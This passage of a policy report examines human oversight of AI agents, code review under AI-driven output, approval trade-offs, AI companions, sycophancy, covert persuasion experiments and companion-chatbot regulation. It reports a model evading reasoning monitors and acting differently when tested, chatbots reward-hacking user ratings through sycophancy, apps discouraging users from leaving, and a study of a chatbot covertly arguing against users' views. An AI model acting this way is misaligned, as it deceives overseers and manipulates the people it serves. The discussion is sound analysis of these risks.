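OpenAI's remedy is encouraging because it took little effort, but it has limits. The company put the instructions into Codex, so another business that builds its own product on the same model can't assume it gets the same benefit. The tests may also become less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a critic of the AI companies'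 safety work, expects test results to become more misleading over time and concludes that merely similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion is partly a forecast, but the narrower worry that a model may report an obstacle more carefully when it recognises it as planted is hard to dismiss. Companies should therefore also compare reports with logs from ordinary work.

### Whether people can review the output

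If agents' reports are incomplete, people have to find the problems by reviewing the work itself. Software is the best place to study this because developers usually submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can examine and comment on before the changes become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in April 2026, and by then its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests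 to AI.

Human review did not keep pace. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of their reviews were approvals without a comment.

Roughly, for every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. If output exactly doubled, the same developers would now produce 200, of which people would review 136 and skip 64. People would be reviewing about 50% more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review would still have grown almost sixfold. The added pull requests were also larger.

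Quality did not measurably decline. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and fixes after merging stayed flat. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or many of the old human reviews had added little. But developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and some faults take longer to surface than the few months in which AI wrote most of the code. He and colleagues also point out that review spreads knowledge of the code within a team, besides finding defects. A company could lose that knowledge for a year without its reversal rate changing.

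He and colleagues regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than an average because the study covered one company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity, especially once a company has made it a target. Developers did not reach the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the count doesn't measure whether customers needed what they built.

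Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before such agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

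Review also depends on who submits the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own any of the code. Maintainers approved AI-assisted work from developers with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than similar work from core members. The pattern was reversed for work written without AI, as one would expect, since newcomers know the code least. The study does not establish why. The newcomers' AI-assisted changes may have been small and easy, or tidy AI-written code may look more trustworthy than code newcomers write themselves.

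Human oversight therefore needs enough reviewer time as well as a procedure. If a company requires human review of every change, then doubles the number of changes without adding reviewers, its staff can follow the rule only by reading less carefully.

### What workers want from an AI co-worker

Choudhuri and colleagues asked people who already work with these systems what they value in them. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities of a great co-worker, such as being curious, decisive or willing to challenge someone's thinking. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 1,534 other employees, of whom 732 rated the qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated them for an AI. Respondents could rate a quality as "detrimental", which let them object to a friendly AI rather than just call friendliness unimportant.

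In the interviews, people distinguished contributing to a decision from having the authority to make it. One wanted AI to help explore the options but added, "I wouldn't want it to make any decision on its own for me." Another was happy with an AI that got 95% of the way but did not want it to do the rest. Several rechecked AI output for matters such as security and accessibility. With a trusted human colleague, by contrast, the clearest sign of competence was no longer needing to check their work.

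The survey found disagreement about whether an AI should be warm, show initiative or take responsibility for outcomes. Initiative is the hardest of these for a company to settle with one rule. An agent that waits for every instruction is little help over an afternoon, but one that takes initiative will sometimes do things nobody asked for. A company could let each worker decide how much initiative an agent takes, within permission limits that apply to everyone. The clerk might let the agent choose the order of the invoices but could not authorize it to pay them.

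Workers in the study also expected things of each other. Choudhuri and colleagues call these expectations "AI work etiquette", the obligations people have when they prepare, share and take responsibility for work done with AI. They cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received careless AI-generated work, and those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. They also cite research in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less or seemed less competent. So a truthful agent may not be enough. If the agent tells the clerk about the March supplier list, the clerk still has to tell the manager, and may have a reason not to.

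These are the stated preferences of employees at one technology company, which sells AI agents and also employed most of the researchers. About one in ten of those invited replied, and most respondents used AI several times a day. The answers are useful for deciding what to build and test, but they don't establish which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

### Asking for approval or granting wide permissions

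An agent can do serious damage if it never asks, but asking about everything wears out the person who has to answer. The clerk's afternoon illustrates this trade-off, using invented but plausible figures.

Between noon and six the agent makes 200 changes: 150 edits to records, 40 emails to suppliers and 10 changes to suppliers' bank details. It gets 2% of each kind wrong. An uncorrected error costs €20 for an edit, €100 for an email and €10,000 for bank details, because a payment goes to the wrong account. The clerk's time costs €40 an hour. A careful check takes two minutes, or five for bank details, and catches 90% of errors. A hurried click takes ten seconds and catches 30%.

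| Arrangement | Requests | Clerk's time | Cost of time | Expected cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide permissions | 0 | None | €0 | €2,140 | €2,140 |
| Approval for everything, with careful checks | 200 | 430 minutes | €287 | €214 | €501 |
| Approval for everything, with hurried clicks | 200 | 33 minutes | €22 | €1,498 | €1,520 |
| Approval for bank details only, with careful checks | 10 | 50 minutes | €33 | €340 | €373 |

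Carefully reviewing every request would take the clerk more than seven hours, longer than the agent needs for the whole job. The clerk would soon start approving requests without checking them carefully, and the company would move from the second row to the third. The third row may also be the most dangerous for the clerk, whose name would be on 200 approvals given this way.

The figures lead to a simple rule. The agent should ask when:

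chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

For an edit, the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × €20 = €0.36 and the check costs €1.33, so asking isn't worthwhile. For bank details, the left side is €180 and the check costs €3.33, so asking is worthwhile. For emails, the figures are closer, at €1.80 and €1.33. Requesting approval for emails too would save about €19 over the afternoon. But if the 40 extra interruptions lowered the clerk's success at checking bank details from 90% to 89%, the added losses of €20 would cancel that gain. Approval requests compete for the clerk's attention, which is a reason to leave out those with little expected benefit.

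Averages also don't show why wide permissions are tempting. If an agent makes ten changes in an afternoon at a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong bank account is about 18%. On roughly four afternoons out of five, every account is right and the approvals look unnecessary. A company that judged them by a good first week could easily drop them.

The company could also remove the agent's right to change bank details and have it prepare a list of changes for a member of staff to enter. Like a limit on a robot's force, this works whatever the reason for the error, including a forged email that tricks the agent. It is slower, and it depends on that person checking the list properly before entering it. For actions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse, it is probably the better choice. The reversible edits can go ahead without approval as long as the agent keeps a record that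 lets the clerk undo them.

None of these arrangements would have caught the outdated supplier list. The agent needed no approval to read an old copy, and the matches it made with that copy looked like any others. Unless the clerk happened to check one of the affected invoices, only the agent's report could have revealed the problem.

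## AI companions and personal assistants: attachment, influence and exit

AI companions are chatbots made for ongoing personal conversation, and people use them largely for the relationship. An accounts clerk, by contrast, wants an agent to finish a job and can then forget about it. Even a personal assistant sold for planning trips and writing emails can become a companion if it remembers its user's habits and worries.

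Suppose a widower talks with a companion app for an hour every evening. The app makes clear that it is an AI, its facts are correct and its developer encrypts the conversations. But whenever he is about to leave, it brings up something he loves to talk about. After a year he has stopped going to his Thursday card game and rarely rings his daughter. An auditor who checked the app for accuracy, security and disclosure would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the relationship rather than any one reply.

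Attachment to an AI companion becomes emotional dependence when it makes a person less able to do without the system or to judge it. Attachment alone is not the problem, since people also grow attached to dogs and radio presenters. The European aviation regulator can forbid attachment to an AI co-pilot, but a companion app fails at its purpose if nobody grows fond of it.

### When the system changes what its user wants

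The usual test of an assistant, whether it does what its user wants, is less useful if the system also influences what the user wants. For example, a widower might rate a companion app higher every month because he has fewer other people to talk to.

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues proposed "socioaffective alignment" to deal with this problem. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that, under this approach, an AI system should meet fixed goals for its tasks and also fit into its user's social and psychological life, which the user and the system shape together. They also describe "social reward hacking", in which a system exploits social cues to get better ratings from users, for example by telling them what they want to hear (sycophancy). If training rewards the replies that users rate highly, and users like being agreed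 with, the model learns to agree even if no developer intended it.

Studies cited by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that chatbots mirror the emotional tone of users' messages and tend to echo their beliefs even when the facts are against them. A small calculation with invented figures shows what a person loses. Suppose the widower is right in 70% of his family disputes and asks an assistant about each one. If p is the chance that it agrees when he is right, and q the chance that it agrees when he is wrong, then:

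chance that he is right, given agreement = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3q)

| Assistant | Agrees when he is right (p) | Agrees when he is wrong (q) | How often it agrees | Chance that he is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 20% | 69% | 91% |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 90% | 94% | 71% |

A user who is right 70% of the time learns almost nothing from a sycophantic assistant's agreement, since he is still only about 70% likely to be right when it agrees. He may still prefer this assistant because it agrees with him far more often than a non-sycophantic one would. An ordinary accuracy test can miss sycophancy if its questions don't reveal what the person asking believes. A better test would ask the model each question twice, on behalf of two people with opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to suit them.

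### The OpenAI and MIT trial

At the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments on how chatbots affect people's social lives. They asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though many talked for less. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format and conversation type. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. The assigned conversations covered personal topics, such as what the person was grateful for; non-personal topics, such as the history of technology; or anything the person liked.

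Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives regression coefficients for loneliness, dependence and problematic use. A positive coefficient means a higher level at the end of the trial, after adjustment for each person's starting level.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
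|---|---|---|---|
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The differences between voice and text were small, and the advantage of voice faded among people who talked for longer each day. Heavier users also spent less time with other people. The participants chose how long to talk, so the results for daily time don't show whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier or whether people talk to it more when they are lonely.

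People assigned to discuss personal topics with the AI ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. If this finding holds up, rules that apply only to products sold as companions would miss some of the risk, because people can come to depend on an assistant they use for practical questions.

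Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the trial also tended to be more dependent on it. This finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory, but it is another reason not to treat rising trust as a sign of success.

The trial covers fairly light use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Nearly three-quarters of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A month of short conversations can't show how talking to a chatbot for an hour every evening would affect a widower over a year. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

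### Evidence of benefit

On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after the four weeks. Fang and colleagues caution that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

Earlier studies found that even short-term chatbot use can reduce loneliness and may help prevent suicide. In the trial, among people who were already quite dependent on chatbots at the start, those assigned to the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those assigned to text. About 23% of the text version's messages reminded people of the value of human connections, and about 15% suggested social activities.

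The same technology could help the widower return to his Thursday card game or become a substitute for it. Much depends on how the app responds when he mentions the game.

### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. They surveyed 4,076 users and ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so no human had to read them. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

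In the study, people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not. These heavy users were also a little more distressed when its voice or personality changed.

Averages over all users can hide a small group who are seriously dependent. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when the study appeared. If one in a thousand had become seriously dependent, that would have been 400,000 people, yet the average dependence score would barely have moved. Developers who want to know whether a product harms people therefore have to report results for its heaviest users separately.

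The two studies also had different results for voice. In everyday use, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, text conversations were more emotional. A likely reason is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, whereas the trial assigned it at random. A company that looked only at its usage data could easily mistake this preference for an effect of voice.

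### Eight weeks of covert argument

A system that people talk to every day might also change their opinions without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting to know a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for eight weeks.

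In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The control group and the third group used the unmodified chatbot, but each member of the third group also had one final conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
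|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support, as if in a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the covert group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument.

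The rarity of the argument does not fully explain the small effect. Even for people who did encounter it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be a weak argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

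Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight afterwards. But even among people whose last opening for the subject came within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10, less than a third of the open effect.

Users in the covert group partly noticed what was happening. They rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it less during the study, and they trusted it about as much as the control group did.

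Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could hardly persuade many people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. This is reassuring about elections but less so about companions, because subjects like whether to visit a daughter or renew a subscription can come up every evening. The widower would often raise these subjects himself, which makes his conversations more like the open one in the experiment. He has also known his companion far longer than four weeks. Participants who already trusted the chatbot shifted more, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but this difference could be due to chance.

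The AI Act addresses the worst cases. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A one-point shift in opinion on basic income would hardly count as significant harm. The widower's isolation might, but a regulator would have to show that the app's behaviour, rather than grief, caused it.

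### California's companion chatbot law

California's governor approved SB 243, a law specifically on AI companions, on 13 October 2025, and it is now in force. New York had passed similar rules earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

The California Legislature's law *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with limited video-game characters and simple voice-controlled speakers. Because of the word "only", the law may cover a general assistant that some people also use for company.

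For all users, operators must:

- say clearly that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

When operators know a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. By default, they must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

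From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The crisis duty is the law's most substantial addition because it requires a response to what is happening to the user, regardless of how good the chatbot's answers are. The yearly figures will be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean that more people are in distress or that detection has improved.

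The law does much less about dependence. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. Slot machines use the same pattern to keep people playing. Another analysis, for the California State Assembly, lists a requirement for outside audits with public summaries. Neither provision is in the final law. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet had opposed the bill.

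The three-hour break reminder also looks poorly matched to the evidence. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under half an hour a day, so it would have reached almost nobody in the trial. The widower would never see it, because he is an adult and talks for an hour at a time.

### China's measures

Emotional dependence is more prominent in China's interim measures on human-like AI services. Five government bodies, led by the internet regulator, published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the authorities saw dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that existing rules did not fully address.

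China's measures apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuing emotional interaction with users. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

This covers much more than California's rule on sexual content, but is also vaguer. A story about a dying dog can make a twelve-year-old inconsolable without doing any harm. Providers may respond by making their characters blander for every user whose age they can't establish. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists national security and the public interest among the stated aims, alongside the rights of citizens. These aims could conflict when a user confides something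 the state objects to.

### The IEEE standards on emulated empathy

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014, in June 2024. It covers "empathic technology", the IEEE working group's term for technology that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Its aim is to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

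The P7014.1 project extended this work to AI that companies market as a partner, including companions, assistants, co-pilots and agents. IEEE (2026) lists the resulting standard as active, with board approval on 12 February 2026. It is a recommended practice, so companies don't have to follow it.

Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the new standard's 29 recommendations, which apply from a product's first concept until its developer withdraws it. Developers should be honest that the system is a machine and should never blur the difference between performing care and feeling it. They should avoid manipulation, sycophancy and tricks to keep people engaged, and design for well-being instead of time spent in the app. Other recommendations cover dependence, crises, intimate data and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead.

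The widower's app would probably not meet the recommendation on engagement, although it could satisfy SB 243. But "design for wellbeing" is hard for an evaluator to measure. A developer could test the app by comparing what it does when a user says goodbye with what it does at other moments. If it introduces a new subject in 30% of goodbyes but only 10% of other pauses, it is probably keeping users from leaving.

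McStay, who chaired the IEEE working group, and Bakir distinguish general concerns about AI, such as privacy and bias, from risks specific to emulated empathy, such as addiction, deception and psychological dependency. The 2019 guidelines already deal with most of the general concerns. They cover the risks specific to emulated empathy less thoroughly, as the table shows.

| Principle | 2019 guidelines | SB 243 | IEEE 7014.1 | Verdict |
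|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on emotional dependence | A question about attachment and addictive behaviour | No duty | Covers dependence and unhealthy relationships | Redefined |
| Breaks | Only implied by the question on addictive behaviour | Reminders for known minors | Design for well-being, not time in the app | Redefined |
| Crisis response | Absent | Protocol and referrals for all users | Covers crisis situations | New |
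| No exploitation of attachment | Manipulation ruled out under human autonomy | No general duty | Rules out manipulation, sycophancy and engagement tricks | Redefined |
| A way to leave | Only a procedure for stopping the system safely | No duty | Extends to the product's withdrawal | New |

### Who keeps the conversations when a company fails

The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows why leaving an AI companion needs its own rules. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that people create characters on the platform and talk with them, often for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and then sought a buyer under court supervision, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

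On 23 November, 42 attorneys general from both main US parties objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Each chat would come with the user's profile, internet address and any risk score the company had assigned. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would not require the buyer to honour requests to delete data or follow the old privacy policy, which stated, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

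The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was a day old when Character.AI chose it. The company later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

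Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform and receive user information so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes accounts of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

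Excluding minors meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, and it probably interrupts few relationships, because Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. For adults, the announcement mentions only the buyer's commitment to high standards of safety and privacy, not a duty to delete chats on request.

Both sides have a point about adults, because privacy and continuity conflict here. A shop that closes can delete its customers' addresses without anyone missing them, but a companion's chat history is also what makes it recognisable to its user. If the widower's app deleted everything, his secrets would be safe, but he would lose the companion that knew his wife's name. He could keep the companion if everything moved to a new owner, but then a company he had never heard of would hold a year of his confidences.

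Privacy in a long relationship with an AI companion includes some control over who runs it. A new owner could keep the character's name and memories but retrain it to sell things, and the user might not notice. The user's agreement to the previous company's privacy policy two years earlier is poor evidence that they consented to this.

The 2019 guidelines address continuity of service through fallback plans, so that a system fails safely. But a sudden shutdown is not safe for a dependent user, even if it causes no technical problems. A practical right to leave would include advance notice, a copy of the history in a usable form, and deletion that also binds any later owner. Before a sale, each user could choose whether their chats transfer, with deletion after a reasonable period if they don't reply. This would lower the sale price, partly at creditors' expense. Some users who missed the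 message would also lose a companion they wanted to keep, so the period should be long and the reminders hard to overlook.

### The objection from paternalism

Adults may reasonably resent rules about whom or what they talk to. Nobody sends reminders to people who read novels late into the night or spend every weekend with the same friend. The widower might say that the app is the best part of his day, and that officials who have never eaten dinner alone should not interfere. The evidence that heavy use causes loneliness is also too weak to justify taking away something he values.

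Much of this objection does not apply, because most of the rules restrict companies. Under a ban on exploiting attachment, the widower could still talk all night, but the developer could not make it harder for him to hang up. A right to leave and a right to take his history with him both give him more choice.

Some defenders of stricter rules would add that dependence weakens the judgement the objection relies on. That can be true, but the argument is dangerous if officials apply it to everyone who is fond of a chatbot. A narrower test would be whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, or has kept using the app even though it gets in the way of things they still say they want.

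Users could also set their own limits in advance. When the widower installs the app, he could ask it to end the conversation at seven on Thursdays so he gets to his card game. Enforcing that limit would respect his own choice, provided he can change it with a day's notice.

The objection is strongest against compulsory limits on adults' time. It also applies to socioaffective alignment, because someone has to decide what a good social life looks like. A developer who trains an app to push every user towards card games is imposing such a view. How much pressure is acceptable depends on the app's role, since a fitness coach may nag where a companion should not.

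A randomized trial could settle part of the dispute. A company could offer optional limits to a randomly chosen group of heavy users, then compare their loneliness and contact with other people after six months with those of heavy users who didn't get the offer. If the group with the offer did better, that would be a good case for making such limits standard, with a way for adults to switch them off.

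## Proposals that start from the relationship

The 2019 guidelines set the same seven requirements for an AI fitness coach as for an AI companion, although people expect different things from each. Some of the Bari researchers object to fixed lists for reasons like this. Others have tried to derive principles from a particular relationship, such as teacher and pupil, teammates, dog and handler, or a community and the developers who build for it.

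### Norms that depend on the role

People judge the same behaviour differently in different relationships. A boss may give an employee orders but not the other way round, and someone who billed a friend for an evening of listening would probably lose the friend. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that norms for AI should also depend on the role a system plays. They describe four functions that a relationship can serve:

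- Care: helping someone because they need it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people who have unequal authority over one another.
- Mating: finding and keeping sexual or romantic partners.

Most relationships call for some of these functions and rule out others. Parents owe care to a young child and have authority over it, while close friends owe each other care but avoid keeping track of favours. In earlier research with American participants, these expectations predicted moral judgements better than family ties or social closeness did.

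Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed, have nobody to talk to and don't know what to do any more. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life, recommends looking for help elsewhere and changes the subject. Earp and colleagues consider this reply out of place from a mental health screener but more understandable from a maths tutor. They don't say whether it would be appropriate from an assistant or a companion, but their accounts of transaction and care suggest an answer.

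| Role | What the user can expect | The refusal | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Teaching, some authority and limited care | Defensible as a boundary, but cold | Respond kindly and help the pupil reach a trusted adult before returning to fractions |
| Personal assistant | Practical help as part of a paid service | Unhelpful, because finding support is a practical task | Offer to find a counsellor or arrange a call with a relative, without posing as a friend |
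| Companion | Attention when the user needs it | A failure in the role the product advertises | Listen, and encourage contact with other people |

The example also shows why a system's role, though it can add duties to a common minimum, should not excuse the system from that minimum. Someone who no longer knows what to do may be in danger, and a good human tutor would not treat that as off-topic. California requires companion chatbots to make crisis referrals, but the reason for the requirement also applies to AI tutors.

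An AI companion's care also differs from a friend's because a company controls the companion. Earp and colleagues compare this with parents who pay a nanny to care for their child. If the money runs out, good parents prepare the child for the change. An AI provider has no comparable concern for its users unless concern is good for business. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning sexual advances, some users reported harm.

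Frequent reminders that the companion's attention depends on a company may upset users, but if reminders are rare, users may confide more than they otherwise would. One compromise is for designers to give the reminder when it affects a decision, for instance before the user shares a medical record that the company will store.

The proposal would mainly redefine transparency. Earp and colleagues would have providers disclose the roles a system is and is not meant to fill, as well as its limits. The system would then remind users of those roles when they try to go beyond them. Earp and colleagues see strong reasons to limit how far an AI tutor can become a child's friend, even if a warmer tutor would be more popular.

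They suggest checking compliance by regularly surveying how users see the system. If 3% of pupils call the tutor a friend in September and 20% do in March, its role has drifted. An evaluator could also send the same message expressing loneliness to several products and compare each reply with the role the provider has published for that product.

Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect, without showing that those expectations are right. For example, patients once expected doctors to decide for them, and many now expect to share in the decision. Roles are also hard to separate in a general assistant, which may explain algebra and discuss a divorce on the same day. Earp and colleagues suggest a main role with limited secondary ones, and giving users some choice over how roles combine. The norms for a general assistant would have to depend on the conversation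 rather than the product's label.

### Qualities of a human-AI team

Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026), in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, start from research on how people work together. They took the Team Diagnostic Survey, a questionnaire that organisations use to find weaknesses in human teams, and asked researchers which of its properties also matter when some members are AI systems. The result is a list of seven qualities, which they divide into 16 finer ones:

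- Boundedness: members can identify each other and know the team's roles.
- Interdependence: members need each other's work and have ways to communicate and coordinate.
- Competency: the team has the skills it needs, and members know each other's strengths and weaknesses.
- Purposefulness: the goals matter to the people concerned, and members know what they are.
- Initiative: the team's structure lets members act independently and anticipate problems.
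- Normativity: members know the team's norms and adjust their behaviour to them.
- Effectiveness: users are satisfied with the work, the team improves over time, and its members learn and are satisfied.

The evidence for the list is thin. Fifty researchers joined the study, but only 15 completed the final questionnaire, and each answered a third of the questions about team properties. When Dell'Anna and colleagues report that all participants considered a property important, that finding is based on five people's answers.

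Some properties of human teams did not transfer well. Participants had trouble applying "effort" to a system with no motivation of its own, and they were unsure what coaching or rewarding an AI would mean. In an earlier version of the work, *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) attribute such limits to the asymmetry between humans and AI.

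The researchers ran three competitions to see whether designers could use the qualities. Fifty-seven people in 24 groups wrote stories about imaginary human-AI teams in research, education, healthcare and cybersecurity. Each group wrote one story in which the collaboration went well and one in which it went badly, then rated from 1 to 5 how much each finer quality, or its absence, had affected the outcome.

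| Quality | Average rating, best case | Average rating, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear team structure | 3.66 | 3.87 |
| Mutual dependency | 3.56 | 3.96 |
| Improvement of the team over time | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| Autonomy | 2.40 | 3.24 |

Autonomy mattered little when things went well but more when they went badly. In some of the worst cases, people depended on the AI without checking it properly. But the groups received the list beforehand and had to build each story around at least one of its qualities. The ratings therefore show that designers can work with these ideas, but they don't show whether real teams with these qualities make fewer mistakes.

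The list would redefine transparency as shared knowledge of roles, abilities, goals and norms. It would also add mutual adjustment, because the team should improve and its members should learn.

An evaluator could test shared knowledge by asking the person and the system separately who is responsible for each task. In the earlier example, the programmer and the agent would each have named the other as responsible for the final tests, which would have revealed the fault before it reached customers. The evaluator could test mutual adjustment by measuring the team's error rate and the programmer's unaided skill every few months. Dell'Anna and colleagues define task performance as user satisfaction, which is a weaker measure because people can be satisfied with work that contains a hidden fault.

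Some participants asked whether an algorithm update changes the team's membership. It practically does for a doctor whose diagnostic system starts making its mistakes on elderly patients instead of younger ones. After such an update, a team-based rule could require a new introduction, in which the doctor sees examples of the new errors before relying on the system again.

### Humans as handlers

One of the four teams the researchers discussed was a shepherd with dogs. Participants considered this team highly interdependent, but noted that people in the human-AI teams could do their jobs without the AI. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, nevertheless uses dogs as a model for AI in medicine and, above all, in war. A dog and an advanced AI system can both be well trained and usually reliable, but still act unexpectedly for reasons their human partner can't see. Wood therefore calls the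 person a "handler" instead of a user.

Wood considers two other comparisons less suitable. Comparing AI to child soldiers makes it seem too unpredictable and brings in the wrongs of using children in war. The centaur, half human and half horse, suggests a fusion of person and machine and obscures the machine's ability to carry out processes on its own.

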